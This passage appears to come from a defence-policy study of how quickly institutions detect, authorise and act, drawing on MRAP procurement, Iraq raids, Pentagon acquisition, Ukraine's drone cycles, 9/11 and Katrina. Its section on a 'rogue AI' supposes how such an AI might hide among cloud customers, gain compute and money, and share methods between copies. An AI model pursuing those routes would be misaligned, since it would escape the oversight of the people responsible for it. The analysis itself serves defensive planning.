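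Lamb and colleagues give the planners more of a motive, arguing that the Marine Corps held out for a future vehicle that would combine an MRAP's protection with better mobility, and that the Army was even less keen on MRAPs. They blame the way the Pentagon decides what its forces need, since it bought the vehicles quickly enough once it had decided. At a hearing in March 2007, General Robert Magnus of the Marine Corps said that MRAPs might cut casualties by as much as two-thirds. He and an Army general also had to explain why they had not budgeted for the vehicles.

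About 26 months passed between the urgent request and Gates's order, and large deliveries began roughly five months later. The system had moved faster on a smaller purchase. In April 2005 a Pentagon task force released $92 million for 122 similar vehicles, mostly for bomb-disposal teams, and the first reached the field in August.

Whether the delay caused many deaths is harder to say. Franz Gayl, a civilian Marine Corps official, accused the service of "gross mismanagement", and CBS News' *Did Armored Vehicle Delay Cost U.S. Lives?* reported the allegation that the delay had led to hundreds of casualties. The general who signed the request told the auditors that the armoured Humvee was good enough against the bombs of early 2005. He said he had asked for MRAPs because he expected insurgents to find a way around it, and he thought delivery would take two to five years. The auditors pointed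 out that he had called the need urgent in his request. His forecast about the insurgents was good. According to the Inspector General, attacks from below increased in the summer of 2006. The later joint programme took about a year from launch to large deliveries, so if the Marines had started one in August 2005, the vehicles would have arrived roughly when the troops began to need them most.

Speed also had drawbacks. MRAPs were heavy, and money spent on them was not available for other equipment. In 2007 the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a defence think tank, questioned the rush in *Of IEDs and MRAPs*, asking how much the Pentagon could put into one kind of protection without weakening its forces for their current mission or for later wars. Barry McCaffrey, a retired general, called the MRAP "the wrong vehicle, too late". Lamb and colleagues reply that the Pentagon should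 have had MRAPs ready earlier but in smaller numbers. If they are right, the earlier delay caused some of the drawbacks of the rush. The Marines had asked for 1,169 vehicles, and by July 2008 the services together wanted 15,838.

### Faster raids

One American organization in Iraq, the military's special operations task force, did become much faster. General Stanley McChrystal took command of it in 2003 and led its campaign against al-Qaeda in Iraq. His raiders were already quick once they had a target, but they often had to wait for one. They seized papers, phones and computers and sent them elsewhere for analysis, but the bags of material could sit unopened while the people named in them moved house.

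McChrystal brought analysts from the intelligence agencies into the same headquarters as the raiders. He held a daily video conference that eventually reached thousands of people, and he let junior commanders approve many operations that had once needed his permission. By his account, the task force went from 18 raids in August 2004 to 300 in August 2006. Evidence from one house could now lead a team to another the same night. Most of the gain came from quicker detection and authorization.

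The effect on the war is much less clear. The task force found al-Qaeda's leader in Iraq, Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, and an air strike killed him in June 2006. Violence then got worse for months, and American deaths peaked in the spring of 2007, well after the raids had reached their new pace. Violence fell later that year, after the United States had sent about 30,000 more troops and many Sunni tribes had turned against al-Qaeda. The raids probably helped, since they removed organizers faster than the group could train new ones, but nobody can separate their effect from that of the other changes with much confidence. The group survived, renamed itself Islamic State and captured Mosul, one of Iraq's largest cities, in 2014.

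A faster pace of raids can also mean more mistakes. If one raid in ten hit the wrong house, a hypothetical rate, 18 raids a month would anger about two families and 300 would anger thirty. McChrystal's changes could have reduced the error rate by giving the raiders better information, but it would have had to fall by about 94% to keep the number of mistakes constant.

### How much would carry over to a rogue AI

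The unequal stakes Mack described would probably favour the state in a conflict with a rogue AI. France could leave Algeria, but a government has nowhere to withdraw to if the attack is on its own banks and power grid. People also accept heavy losses when they believe their survival is at risk, as the British did in the Second World War. But they would have to recognize the danger first, and a rogue AI's thefts might pass for ordinary crime for months if it stole only modest amounts.

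Insurgents could turn a stalemate into a victory because the foreign power eventually went home. A rogue AI would gain from a stalemate only if it could use the time to acquire more computers, money or influence. If the state could keep the AI from growing, waiting would do the state little harm.

Hiding is the condition most likely to hold. Arreguín-Toft says guerrillas need a sanctuary and a population that will give them food, information and recruits. A rogue AI could hide among the ordinary customers of cloud companies, or in countries whose governments refuse to cooperate, and it might buy or steal the help that guerrillas get from sympathizers. But it would still run on machines that belong to someone and use electricity, so a state could try to remove its cover. Russia did this to the Murids, Muslim fighters in the Caucasus who raided its forts and disappeared into the beech forests.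 The Russians cut down nearly all of Chechnya's forest, and by 1859 they could bring up the heavy guns that destroyed the Murids' mountain strongholds. Russia won, but slowly, since the war had begun in 1830. A state today might similarly check the identity of everyone who rents large amounts of computing power, but this would burden many innocent customers and would work only if most countries joined in.

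Attackers and defenders could both adapt faster than they did in Iraq. Bomb-makers had to teach one another, whereas copies of an AI could share a new method almost at once. Defenders could also copy their sanctioned AI. Mack writes that an occupying army is weak everywhere if it spreads out and leaves areas unguarded if it concentrates. Software eases that problem because the same program can protect thousands of networks at once, provided their owners have agreed to install it. Delivering it would also take much less time than delivering 12,000 trucks. But decisions and approvals took up the 26 months before Gates's order, and they could take just as long for software.

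## Pentagon procurement and Ukraine's drone war

The Pentagon bought its mine-resistant trucks for Iraq in an emergency, and the design already existed. Weapons that still have to be developed take much longer to reach American troops, with the most expensive kinds taking over twelve years on average. In Ukraine, both armies have kept changing their drones since 2022, sometimes within weeks. These figures measure different things, so the gap in speed is smaller than they suggest, but much of it remains in a fairer comparison.

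### From requirement to fielding

The Pentagon has to coordinate three systems before it can buy something new. One sets requirements, which state what a weapon must be able to do, another allocates money, and a third runs the programmes that develop and buy weapons. The budgeting system dates from 1961 and is called PPBE, after its four phases: planning, programming, budgeting and execution. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), each cycle typically begins more than two years before the year in which the Pentagon spends the money.

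Officials first turn national strategy into guidance for the armed services. Each service then writes a five-year spending plan and turns the first year of that plan into a detailed budget request. The request goes to the White House budget office in December and usually to Congress in February, for a fiscal year that begins on 1 October. Once Congress has appropriated the money, officials can sign a contract and the contractor can build prototypes. Engineers test whether the weapon meets its specification, and ordinary troops then try it in realistic conditions. The weapon reaches "initial operational capability" when some units have it and can operate and maintain it.

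A new idea can stall at any of these points, but the budget delays it even when everybody agrees. Suppose a unit finds that an enemy has learned to jam its drones, and that a replacement would count as a new programme.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| March 2027 | The unit reports the problem |
| Summer 2027 | Its service puts a replacement in the five-year plan |
| December 2027 | The Pentagon sends its request to the White House |
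| February 2028 | The president sends the budget to Congress |
| 1 October 2028 | The fiscal year begins, but Congress has passed only a stopgap |
| March 2029 | Congress passes the full budget, and the programme can sign a contract |

In this invented case, two years pass before development starts. A problem that came up in September 2027 would miss the service's plan and probably wait another year. The late budget is realistic, since Congress passed the defence appropriation for fiscal year 2024 almost six months into that year. The *Final Report* (2024) of the Commission on PPBE Reform, which Congress set up to study the process, says that stopgap laws generally prohibit new projects. Officials can move money between programmes during the year, but the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Planning, Programming, Budgeting, and Execution (PPBE)* explains that they usually have to notify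 Congress or get its approval first.

The commission credited the budget process with giving many stakeholders a say and making officials count costs over several years. But one of the most consistent complaints its members heard was that the process lacked agility. Hale and Lord, who led the commission, estimated that building and passing a budget takes two years or more, and that the money is then spent over another one to ten.

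A programme that already has money avoids some of this delay, because its managers may be able to order a better radio under an existing contract. Similarly, an agency facing a rogue AI would not have to wait for funding to use any sanctioned AI it was already paying for, but it might have to wait until the next budget cycle to buy a tool that nobody had planned for.

### Twelve years to deliver

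The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviews the Pentagon's costliest weapons every year. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), published in July, covers 104 programmes with a combined planned cost of more than $2.4 trillion. Of these, 75 are major programmes, 23 are on a fast track that should take no more than five years, and six have not formally started.

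The average major programme is now expected to take just over 12 years from its start to initial operational capability. The 43 programmes that have already reached that stage took 11 years on average, and 17 that have not are expected to take about 12.4. The average for all 60 is about 11.4 years, so the 12-year figure seems to describe only programmes that have yet to reach initial capability. It excludes six programmes that have no new delivery date, mostly because of long delays, and GAO expects the average to rise.

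Some headlines, including *Pentagon's top new weapons programs are 12 years behind schedule* (Peck, 2026), misreported the 12-year timeline as a delay, but a programme that takes 12 years as planned is on time. In the past year, two of the programmes that GAO examined closely officially postponed delivery by more than a year. Another eight postponed earlier steps, such as operational tests or the decision to start full production, so their delivery dates are hard to believe.

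Waiting for permission accounts for only part of the 12 years. Submarines and satellites are hard to build, and GAO puts much of the blame on how programmes begin. A service fixes its requirements before design starts and then spends years building to them, even if the threat changes. GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (June 2026) describes an incentive to start fast. Programmes must secure long-range funding before anyone fully understands what they can deliver, and managers hurry to award contracts so that another programme doesn't get the money.

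The Navy, for example, committed over $3.4 billion to six Constellation-class frigates before finishing the basic design, and in November 2025 it cancelled four of them. The Army produced nearly 10,000 augmented-reality headsets that don't meet soldiers' needs and will go into storage. The Space Force spent 13 years and more than $7 billion on new ground control software for GPS satellites, then ended the programme in April 2026. Quicker approval would not have rescued any of these programmes, and the services might have committed the money sooner. The successful companies that GAO studied reconsider each product at least every six months and make their largest investments only after they have a basic version that works.

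The fast track, which the Pentagon calls the middle tier of acquisition, lets programmes skip many of the usual reviews, but engineers still need time to make a new technology work. Between 2018 and 2025, 18 of 40 programmes entered it with immature technology. GAO uses a nine-point scale on which a technology generally counts as mature at level 7, when a prototype has worked in realistic conditions. Some of the programmes were at level 3 or 4. A replacement for the Army's infantry fighting vehicle had been on the track for seven years before its managers identified its critical technologies, several of which turned out to be immature. By contrast, the F-15EX fighter entered with mature technology and reached full production within five years.

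### From radio control to cables

The small attack drones used in Ukraine began as cheap hobby technology. A pilot watches the drone's camera feed through video goggles and steers the drone by radio into a vehicle or trench. Both armies responded with jammers, which broadcast noise on the drone's frequencies until the pilot loses the picture or control. Pilots switched to frequencies the jammers did not cover or used radios that hop between several, and jammer crews then widened their coverage.

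Fibre-optic control made some drones immune to jamming. The drone unrolls a thin glass cable as it flies, and the cable carries the picture and commands. The cable also gives off no radio signal for the enemy to detect, but it adds weight, limits range and can snag or break. Another solution to jamming is software that steers the drone over the last stretch after the pilot has lost contact. Ifri, a French research institute, reports that people still make the decisions to kill.

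If soldiers can't jam a drone, they have to stop it physically. They hang nets over roads and fire shotguns, and Ukraine has built interceptor drones that chase larger drones. Russia then began mass-producing a reconnaissance drone that detects approaching interceptors and dodges them automatically, according to The Strategist's *Ever-faster weapon cycles* (2025).

The same article, from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's website, estimates that new battlefield technology stayed useful for about seven months in 2022, five or six in 2023, three or four in 2024, and only four to six weeks by early 2025. The article does not name a source for the figures or define when a technology stops being useful, so they are better taken as an informed impression than as a measurement. In the summer of 2025, Samuel Bendett, an American specialist in Russian drones, put the cycle at two weeks to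 three months, as reported by CEPA, the Center for European Policy Analysis. If four to six weeks is right, 17 to 26 generations of technology would pass during the two-year wait in the budget table.

CEPA also describes how Ukraine adapted its drones to Russian attacks in fog. By the autumn of 2025 drones had made Russian armoured vehicles so vulnerable that most attacks were on foot. In October the Russians began sending vehicles forward in thick fog, which ordinary drone cameras can't see through. In early November they broke through around Pokrovsk, a fortress city in eastern Ukraine, which hastened the collapse of its defences. The Ukrainians responded by fitting many of their drones with thermal cameras. Russian gains peaked at about 27 square miles a day at the start of December and fell to four by the end of the year.

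Ukraine therefore took about two months to respond, which was quick by any army's standards but too slow to help at Pokrovsk. The cameras may not have caused all of the later slowdown in Russia's advance. Russia had 35,000 soldiers killed and wounded in December, and losses on that scale could have slowed the advance even without the cameras.

### Units that choose their own weapons

TWZ's *Critical Weapons Development Lessons From Ukraine Are Not Being Learned* reports that the government and large contractors directed almost all of Ukraine's arms industry before 2022. After the invasion, volunteers and combat units began buying equipment directly, and hundreds of small firms started making it. Soldiers can tell a manufacturer about a failure the same day it happens. David Kirichenko, a war correspondent quoted by CEPA, thinks this contact is how an army stays ahead.

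The government has since built purchasing around it. Drone units earn points for the targets they destroy, with more for valuable targets such as enemy drone pilots, and an online shop lets units order equipment from a catalogue. The people who notice a problem can therefore choose the product that might solve it. This pre-delegated authority to spend removes most of the authorization step. The system's records also show commanders which units are effective and supply data for training AI models.

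By 2025 this freedom had produced what The Strategist calls "a zoo of incompatible systems", which must make repairs and training harder. Units may also neglect useful jobs that earn few points.

Bureaucracy still slows Ukraine too. In early 2023, Dignitas Ukraine, a volunteer group run by Lyuba Shipovich, designed a mobile workshop for repairing drones. Certification took nine months, even though the group had written the criteria itself. If new technology stayed current for five or six months that year, many of the drones the workshop was meant to repair were out of date by the time officials approved it.

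CEPA puts the American cycle for comparable technology at three or four years, and notes that the US Army is only now buying its first heavy bomber drones, a type that Ukraine developed in the spring of 2022. But much of Ukraine's speed comes from the war. Its engineers get results from the front within days, and its soldiers put up with unfinished equipment because they may otherwise have none. An army at peace has to guess what will work, and it has less reason to risk guessing wrong.

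### Russia's continual redesign of the Geran

Russia has one of the world's largest military bureaucracies, but it has adapted quickly. In 2022 it bought Shahed drones from Iran. These are propeller-driven flying bombs that follow a preset route for hundreds of miles. Russia then agreed to pay $1.75 billion to build them itself under the name Geran. *From Shahed to Geran*, by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, traces the changes since then.

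| Change | First appearance | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Mobile-phone modem that reports the drone's position | November 2023, in a box taped to the tail fin | Standard by early 2025 and on almost every drone by June |
| Jet engine | January 2024, on an Iranian-built drone | Russia was setting up its own production a year later |
| Starlink satellite terminal | September 2024 | Dropped |
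| Radio that passes signals from drone to drone | Summer 2025 | On all series by early 2026 |
| Stronger airframes for jet-powered drones | 2026 | Replaced the earlier jet model by August |

The Geran's satellite navigation has changed most often. Each extra antenna element lets the receiver cancel interference from one more direction, so a four-element antenna can resist three jammers and a sixteen-element antenna can resist fifteen. The Geran had four elements in 2023. Ukraine's monthly interception rate rose from 77% in February 2024 to 97% in May, and an apparent Russian technical report attributed the rise to a faulty eight-element design, though the Geran may never have carried that antenna. A better eight-element antenna was in use by January 2025 and a sixteen-element one by March. A Ukrainian air force official claimed in early 2026 that jamming still neutralized nearly half of the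 Gerans in some night attacks.

Most of the dates suggest that this cycle takes months, rather than the weeks CSIS describes. The antennas changed every two or three months at their quickest, and the modem took over a year to become standard. Small changes to frequencies or tactics may well be faster. Even at a pace of months, the redesign is far faster than an American programme, partly because two factories work in parallel and both rely on commercial parts. The factory at Alabuga, east of Moscow, tries out rough improvisations in combat, while the one at Izhevsk usually builds more polished versions.

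For most of this time, Russia kept the Iranian airframe and changed only what it carried. That airframe could not withstand sharp turns at jet speeds, so engineers designed new ones, which appeared about four years after the first Shaheds arrived. Russia reduced drone production while its factories switched over, a temporary loss of the kind Hannan and Freeman expected from core changes. Four years for a new airframe is a fairer comparison with an American weapons programme than a few weeks for a new radio. It is still much less than twelve years, but a Geran is also far simpler than a bomber or a submarine.

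Production volume may matter more than innovation. Ukrainian intelligence estimated in 2025 that Russia could build up to 2,700 of these attack drones a month, and on 7 September Russia launched 805 drones and decoys at once. An interceptor missile can cost more than ten times as much as the drone it destroys. If Ukraine shot down 90% of 2,700 drones, 270 would get through. Raising the rate to 95% would halve that number, but Russia could undo the gain by doubling production, much as insurgents in Iraq planted more bombs when fewer of them worked. Vitaliy Goncharuk, a former chair of Ukraine's Artificial Intelligence Committee, told The Strategist that "innovation is not the decisive factor" and that the real competition is to produce more.

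### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

The American government has tried to speed up its own system. In April 2025 President Trump ordered a review of acquisition rules. In November Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to abolish its joint requirements process, and a new strategy called for managing related weapons together as a portfolio instead of one programme at a time. The strategy also suggested a new route for combining off-the-shelf sensors and weapons within 24 months of a request. Congress passed reforms in the defence act for fiscal year 2026, including measures to favour commercial products.

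The armed services have begun rewriting their policies to match. On 3 December 2026, GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* compared their plans with the practices of leading companies and found that the plans only partly follow them. The plans let more people advise portfolio managers, but they don't fully commit the services to developing weapons in stages or give the managers enough power to make trade-offs. Some officials were reluctant to hand over that power, and the services struggled to coordinate requirements, budgets and acquisition, which have long been separate. A manager who cannot cut one project to pay for another may still have to wait for the next budget.

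Nobody has yet measured a gain in speed from the reforms. The average delivery time got longer in the July assessment, but this is weak evidence about the reforms, because work on most of the weapons assessed began years earlier. Even a good reform of how programmes begin would hardly change the average before the 2030s. A better early sign would be fewer fast-track programmes starting with immature technology. GAO recommended in July that the Pentagon require mature technology from the start, or develop the immature parts separately, and the Pentagon agreed.

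The United States can field a simple weapon faster when somebody else has already proved it. American forces have deployed LUCAS, their own version of the Shahed drone, but CSIS doubts that the Pentagon could keep redesigning it at Russia's pace.

### Cuts to weapons testing

Hegseth also cut the office that checks whether new weapons work. Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 to get independent judgements, since a service that has spent years on a weapon has reasons to overlook its faults. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to drop work the law did not require and to shed staff. He estimated that this would save $300 million a year and help get weapons to troops faster, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026).

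GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) lists 89 civilian posts in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 by January 2026. Breaking Defense gives a higher starting figure of 126 posts, 106 of them filled. The office oversaw 265 programmes in fiscal year 2024 but 173 in 2025, partly because the Pentagon had cancelled or merged some of them. With 30 posts, that left almost six programmes per post, compared with about three before the cuts.

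Staff told GAO that they had taken on more programmes than before, or programmes in unfamiliar fields. They thought the cuts made it more likely that troops would receive weapons with undocumented faults. They also worried that the services might use the fast track to avoid tests. *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026) reports that the office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 fast-track efforts in February 2026. Congress had given it $10.6 million two years earlier to oversee more of them.

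GAO identified a risk, but did not find a weapon that had reached troops with a hidden fault because of the cuts. Such a fault would also be harder to find with fewer testers. There is also no good evidence that the cuts have made deliveries faster. In August 2026, Senator Warren's office (2026) complained that the Pentagon had still not produced any analysis to justify the cuts.

Less testing might be reasonable for a drone like Russia's Geran. If an experiment fails, Russia loses one cheap, uncrewed drone, and its engineers can try again the following month. The case for less testing is weaker for equipment that soldiers' lives depend on and that an army will keep for decades. *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*, by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, reports that DOT&E dropped operational testing of the XM7, the Army's new rifle. The XM7 is due to succeed the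 M16 family, whose many malfunctions helped persuade Congress to create the office.

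## Late authority on September 11 and in Hurricane Katrina

Budgets and approvals can delay weapons programmes by years, but in an emergency a delay of a few minutes can be too long. The attacks of September 11, 2001 lasted an hour and 49 minutes, from the first hijacking to the last crash. Permission to shoot down airliners reached the air-defence centre responsible for New York and Washington 28 minutes after the last crash. Four years later, New Orleans had more than two days' warning of Hurricane Katrina, but enough buses to evacuate the flooded city did not arrive until the third day after the storm.

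### A procedure for ordinary hijackings

In 2001 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) directed civilian air traffic, and NORAD, a joint American and Canadian command, defended the airspace. A controller who learned of a hijacking was supposed to tell a supervisor, who would pass the news up through managers to a hijack coordinator at FAA headquarters. The coordinator would ask the Pentagon's command centre for a fighter escort, and the command centre would ask the office of the secretary of defense for approval. If that office agreed, the order would go down through NORAD to the fighter pilots, who were to follow the airliner discreetly from five miles behind.

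The 9/11 Commission found in its 2004 report that this procedure was based on three assumptions: that the hijacked plane would be easy to identify, that there would be time to consult both chains of command, and that the hijackers would not use the plane as a missile. Past hijackings had given officials little reason to doubt these assumptions, and no one had carried out a multiple hijacking for more than 30 years.

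The number of NORAD sites with fighters on alert had also fallen since the Cold War, from 26 to seven. NORAD's northeastern sector, known as NEADS, had two pairs of fighters ready to launch, one at Otis on Cape Cod and one at Langley in Virginia.

### Four flights

| | American 11 | United 175 | American 77 | United 93 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely takeover | 8:14 | 8:42–8:46 | 8:51–8:54 | 9:28 |
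| Controllers suspect a hijacking | 8:25 | 8:53 | 9:21 | 9:32 |
| NEADS hears about the flight | 8:38 | 9:03 | 9:34 | 10:07 |
| Crash | 8:46 | 9:03 | 9:37 | 10:03 |

When the pilots of American 11 stopped answering, their controller followed the routine for a broken radio. At 8:25 he heard a hijacker's voice. FAA headquarters began to follow the hijacking procedure but did not call the Pentagon, so at 8:34 the FAA's Boston centre bypassed the chain of command and tried to reach the military directly. One of the bases it tried no longer had fighters on alert. At 8:38 the centre reached the Northeast Air Defense Sector (NEADS), whose commander asked his general for permission to launch. The general told him to "go ahead and scramble them, and we'll get authorities later." The order went out at 8:46, as the plane hit the World Trade Center, and the fighters took off from Otis Air National Guard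 Base at 8:53.

Detection took 24 minutes from the takeover, including 13 between the controller's realization and the call that reached NEADS. Decision and authorization together took eight minutes. Action took 39, because the fighters circled off Long Island without a target and did not reach Manhattan until 9:25. The full response took 71 minutes and the attack took 33, which leaves an exposure window of 38 minutes. That figure is, if anything, too low, because the pilots still had no permission to fire when they arrived.

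The controller responsible for United 175 was busy looking for American 11 and did not notice for four minutes that United 175's transponder, which identifies a plane to radar, had changed its code. Around 8:55 a New York manager tried to warn the regional managers about a second hijacking, but they were discussing a hijacked plane, presumably American 11, and refused to be disturbed.

American 77 disappeared from its controller's screen at 8:56. He didn't know about the other hijackings and concluded that it had crashed, so his centre asked the Air Force to look for wreckage. The plane flew east towards Washington for 36 minutes without anyone seeing it. NEADS learned that it was missing only because it had telephoned an FAA centre about something else. The Langley fighters were already in the air, chasing American 11, which the FAA had mistakenly reported as still flying. A generic flight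 plan had also sent them out over the ocean. When American 77 hit the Pentagon, the fighters were about 150 miles away.

United 93 is the clearest case of delayed authorization. Word of the hijacking reached FAA headquarters by 9:34. Two minutes later, the Cleveland centre asked whether anyone had requested fighters and offered to call a nearby base itself. The FAA's national command centre replied that people much higher up had to make that decision. At 9:49 the command centre asked headquarters again and was told that everybody had just left the room. Headquarters never requested fighters. Cleveland was still waiting for permission when the plane crashed, 27 minutes after the centre had first asked. Boston had reached the military in four minutes by ignoring the procedure.

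### The order to shoot

Before September 11, officials understood that only the president or the secretary of defense could order the military to shoot down an airliner. President Bush was in Florida, and his calls to Washington kept dropping. Between 10:10 and 10:15, Vice President Cheney, in a shelter under the White House, authorized fighters to engage a plane that was reportedly 80 miles away. The plane was United 93, which had already crashed. Cheney said that Bush had approved the idea in an earlier call. The 9/11 Commission found no document recording that call, but Bush confirmed the order at about 10:20.

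NEADS officers received the authorization in an instant message at 10:31 but did not pass it on, because they were unsure what the pilots should do with it. The pilots over Washington had orders only to identify aircraft, and shortly after 10:10 NEADS had told them not to shoot. At 10:39 Cheney mistakenly told Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld that the pilots had the order. By then another set of fighters was taking off from Andrews Air Force Base, outside Washington, at the Secret Service's request. Their pilots could decide for themselves whether to fire. Bush and Cheney did not know about these fighters, and the Commission found no evidence that NORAD's headquarters did either.

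Faster authorization alone probably would not have changed any of the four outcomes. The Otis fighters took seven minutes to get airborne after the order and later covered 115 miles in 12 minutes. At that pace, if NEADS had heard about American 11 at 8:25 and launched them at once, they would have flown the 153 miles to New York by 8:48, over a minute too late. If NEADS had launched them when it did hear, at 8:38, they could have been over Manhattan at 9:01, two minutes before the second crash. But nobody had told NEADS about United 175, and the pilots had no authority to shoot. With American 77 the problem was detection. Langley is about 130 miles from Washington, so even on the right heading its fighters would have arrived about six minutes after the Pentagon was hit.

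Faster authorization might have mattered for United 93 if its passengers had not fought back. The Commission estimated that the plane would have reached Washington between 10:13 and 10:23. NEADS would then have had 6 to 16 minutes to find it, get permission and direct pilots who did not know that the threat came from airliners. The lead pilot thought a Russian cruise missile had hit the Pentagon. A prompt request from the FAA at 9:36 would have added about half an hour, enough to make an interception plausible. The passengers, who needed no one else's approval, heard about the other attacks by telephone, voted and rushed the cockpit 29 minutes after the takeover.

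Warning pilots was a less drastic option than shooting down planes. At 9:07 the Boston centre asked the FAA's command centre to tell planes in the air to secure their cockpits, but the Commission found no evidence that anyone acted on the request. A United Airlines dispatcher, Ed Ballinger, began warning his flights at 9:19 on his own initiative. His message reached United 93 at 9:24. Two minutes before the hijackers attacked, the puzzled captain asked him to confirm it. A warning at 9:07 would have given the crew another 17 minutes to understand it and done little harm on flights that were in no danger.

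Standing permission to shoot down planes would have saved time, but with information this poor it could also have killed innocent people. Around 10:30 the White House shelter heard that a hijacked plane was only five to ten miles away, and Cheney again gave the order to shoot it down, but the aircraft was a medical helicopter. NEADS had also spent part of the morning tracking Delta 1989, an ordinary flight that the Boston centre had guessed might be hijacked. A government that could instantly shut down any data centre it suspected of hosting a rogue AI would face a similar problem if hospitals used the same machines.

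### A storm that officials had rehearsed

On September 11, officials had a procedure that didn't fit the attack. Before Katrina, officials had an accurate forecast and a draft plan for a nearly identical storm, but the authority to use them was divided among a city, a state and several federal agencies.

After Hurricane Georges veered away from New Orleans at the last moment in 1998, Louisiana officials started to ask what would have happened if it had hit the city. *Hurricane Pam*, a chapter of the Senate's 2006 report on Katrina, describes how they asked the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) for planning money in August 2000 but did not get enough to hold an exercise until 2004. More than 300 people then spent a week in July working through an imaginary storm called Pam, which flooded the city, killed 67,000 people and left 200,000 to 300,000 needing evacuation afterwards. Louisiana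 officials dropped evacuation before the storm from the exercise, partly because FEMA had found the original proposal too expensive and partly because other studies covered that evacuation. Planners had to postpone a follow-up session that September because FEMA could not find $15,000 for travel.

Participants later worked out that agencies should have 600 buses and 1,200 drivers ready 50 hours before a storm arrived. In July 2005 they judged their transport planning less than 10% complete. A contractor rushed a draft to FEMA on Saturday 27 August. Katrina came ashore on Monday morning, so under that timetable the buses should already have been ready when the draft was sent.

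The exercise helped rescuers, who used its method of taking people to the nearest dry ground first and moving them on from there. But nobody had arranged enough transport for the second step. The Senate's full report, *Hurricane Katrina*, concluded that officials ignored many of Pam's warnings or applied them inadequately.

### Waiting for a request

*A Failure of Initiative* (2006), the House Select Bipartisan Committee's report on Hurricane Katrina, found that state and city leaders had adequate warning 56 hours before landfall. Governor Kathleen Blanco and Mayor Ray Nagin delayed a mandatory evacuation of New Orleans until 19 hours before landfall. Most people with cars got out in time, but about 100,000 residents had no transport of their own.

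Federal aid normally works as a "pull" system. A city or parish (Louisiana's equivalent of a county) asks the state for what it needs, and the state asks FEMA. This system suits most disasters because local officials know best what is missing, but it fails when a flood has destroyed their offices and telephones. The national plan therefore had an annex for catastrophes that let federal agencies "push" supplies and rescuers in without waiting for requests.

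Michael Chertoff, the secretary of homeland security, never invoked the annex. On Tuesday evening, about 36 hours after landfall, he designated Katrina an "incident of national significance", which was meant to set off federal coordination. The House committee thought he should have done so on Saturday. His department replied that the annex was for disasters with little or no notice, although the annex's text did not limit it to those.

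Federal agencies could legally help without the label, because President Bush had declared an emergency in Louisiana on Saturday and federal law already allowed agencies to act before states asked. Bill Carwile, FEMA's coordinator in Mississippi, had worked closely with Craig Fugate, Florida's emergency director, the year before. Fugate sent search teams, water and ice to Mississippi in response to emails and spoken requests, and Carwile promised to sort out the paperwork later. Louisiana officials asked for supplies during conference calls but never received them, because FEMA staff expected written requests to follow. The rules were the same in both states, so part of the difference probably came from trust between the people applying them.

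Detection failed too, despite the forecasts. Marty Bahamonde, a FEMA official in New Orleans, heard at about 11 a.m. on Monday that a levee had broken. He saw the break from a Coast Guard helicopter that evening and telephoned FEMA's director, Michael Brown. His report reached the White House just after midnight, but officials there did not consider it confirmed until about 6:30 a.m. on Tuesday. White House adviser Ken Rapuano said that earlier confirmation would have changed nothing, since rescues were already under way. The House committee disagreed, because a broken levee meant the whole city would have to be evacuated. A FEMA official at the Superdome made the first federal request for buses on Tuesday, after seeing the water approaching. Large numbers of buses arrived on Thursday.

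### Two armies

A request for regular troops had to go from the state to FEMA's coordinator, then to a military coordinator, a joint task force, Northern Command, the office of the secretary of defense and the Joint Staff before orders came back down. At each stage, officers checked that the request was legal and that they could meet it. Paul McHale, an assistant secretary of defense, said that the Pentagon eventually drafted requests to itself and sent them to FEMA, which copied them and sent them back.

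The National Guard could move sooner than regular troops because it answered to the governors. The region had 8,573 Guard troops and 1,000 regulars on 30 August, and 22,624 Guard troops and 4,631 regulars on 3 September. Late on 2 September the White House proposed putting both forces in Louisiana under one general, who would answer to Governor Blanco for the Guard and to President Bush for the regulars. Blanco refused the next day.

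The dispute probably did little to delay the evacuation, which was nearly over by then. Jeff Smith, who coordinated Louisiana's response, blamed the unused annex for the late arrival of regular troops, but the House committee found that the annex as written would have delayed them anyway.

Confusion over command did more harm at lower levels. At the Superdome, National Guard officers and the police each said the other force was in charge. Coast Guard Admiral Thad Allen, who replaced Brown as the senior federal official, at first had no legal power to spend federal money or direct other agencies.

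The White House's review proposed that the federal government take over the whole response in "extraordinary circumstances", according to The Washington Times (2006). David Heyman, a security analyst, objected in the Los Angeles Times' *White House Reports Lessons From Katrina* that it was unclear what would put the military in charge. Without a clear trigger, officials could end up arguing over whether the takeover clause applied. Governors and federal officials later settled on a less drastic arrangement. The Cipher Brief's *Harvey Tests Post Katrina Military Response Reforms* describes a "dual status commander" who leads both state and federal forces, while the governor and the president each keep their authority.

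### Rescuers who needed no orders

The Coast Guard belonged to the same department as FEMA, but its local commanders could begin a rescue without a request from a state or an order from Washington. *A Failure of Initiative* recounts that nine Coast Guard helicopters were working over New Orleans by Monday evening. A Coast Guard plane from Florida was on its way to inspect oil rigs when its crew heard the helicopters' radio traffic and diverted to the city, where the plane could relay their messages. By its own count, the Coast Guard rescued or evacuated more than 33,500 people, including about 9,400 patients from hospitals and nursing homes.

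This independence had drawbacks. Scott Wells, a senior FEMA official, complained that Coast Guard officers refused to plan searches jointly with FEMA and the state, but Captain Bruce Jones, who ran the air operation, thought that two separate commands had divided the work well. The House committee found that poor coordination among rescuers in general left some residents without food and water for days. Helicopters and boats also brought people to a motorway junction called the Cloverleaf faster than anyone took them away. By Thursday, 6,000 to 7,000 people were waiting there, and two state police officials at the junction could not find out who was in charge.

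Still, the Coast Guard had good reasons to trust its crews. Rescue was their daily work, and they could see who needed help. A crew that picked up somebody who was in no danger wasted fuel and time, whereas a pilot who shot down the wrong airliner would have killed everyone aboard. The case for letting junior people act alone is much stronger when their mistakes do little harm. By that reasoning, it is safer to let them block one stolen password than to let them cut off a whole network.

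### Hindsight in the inquiries

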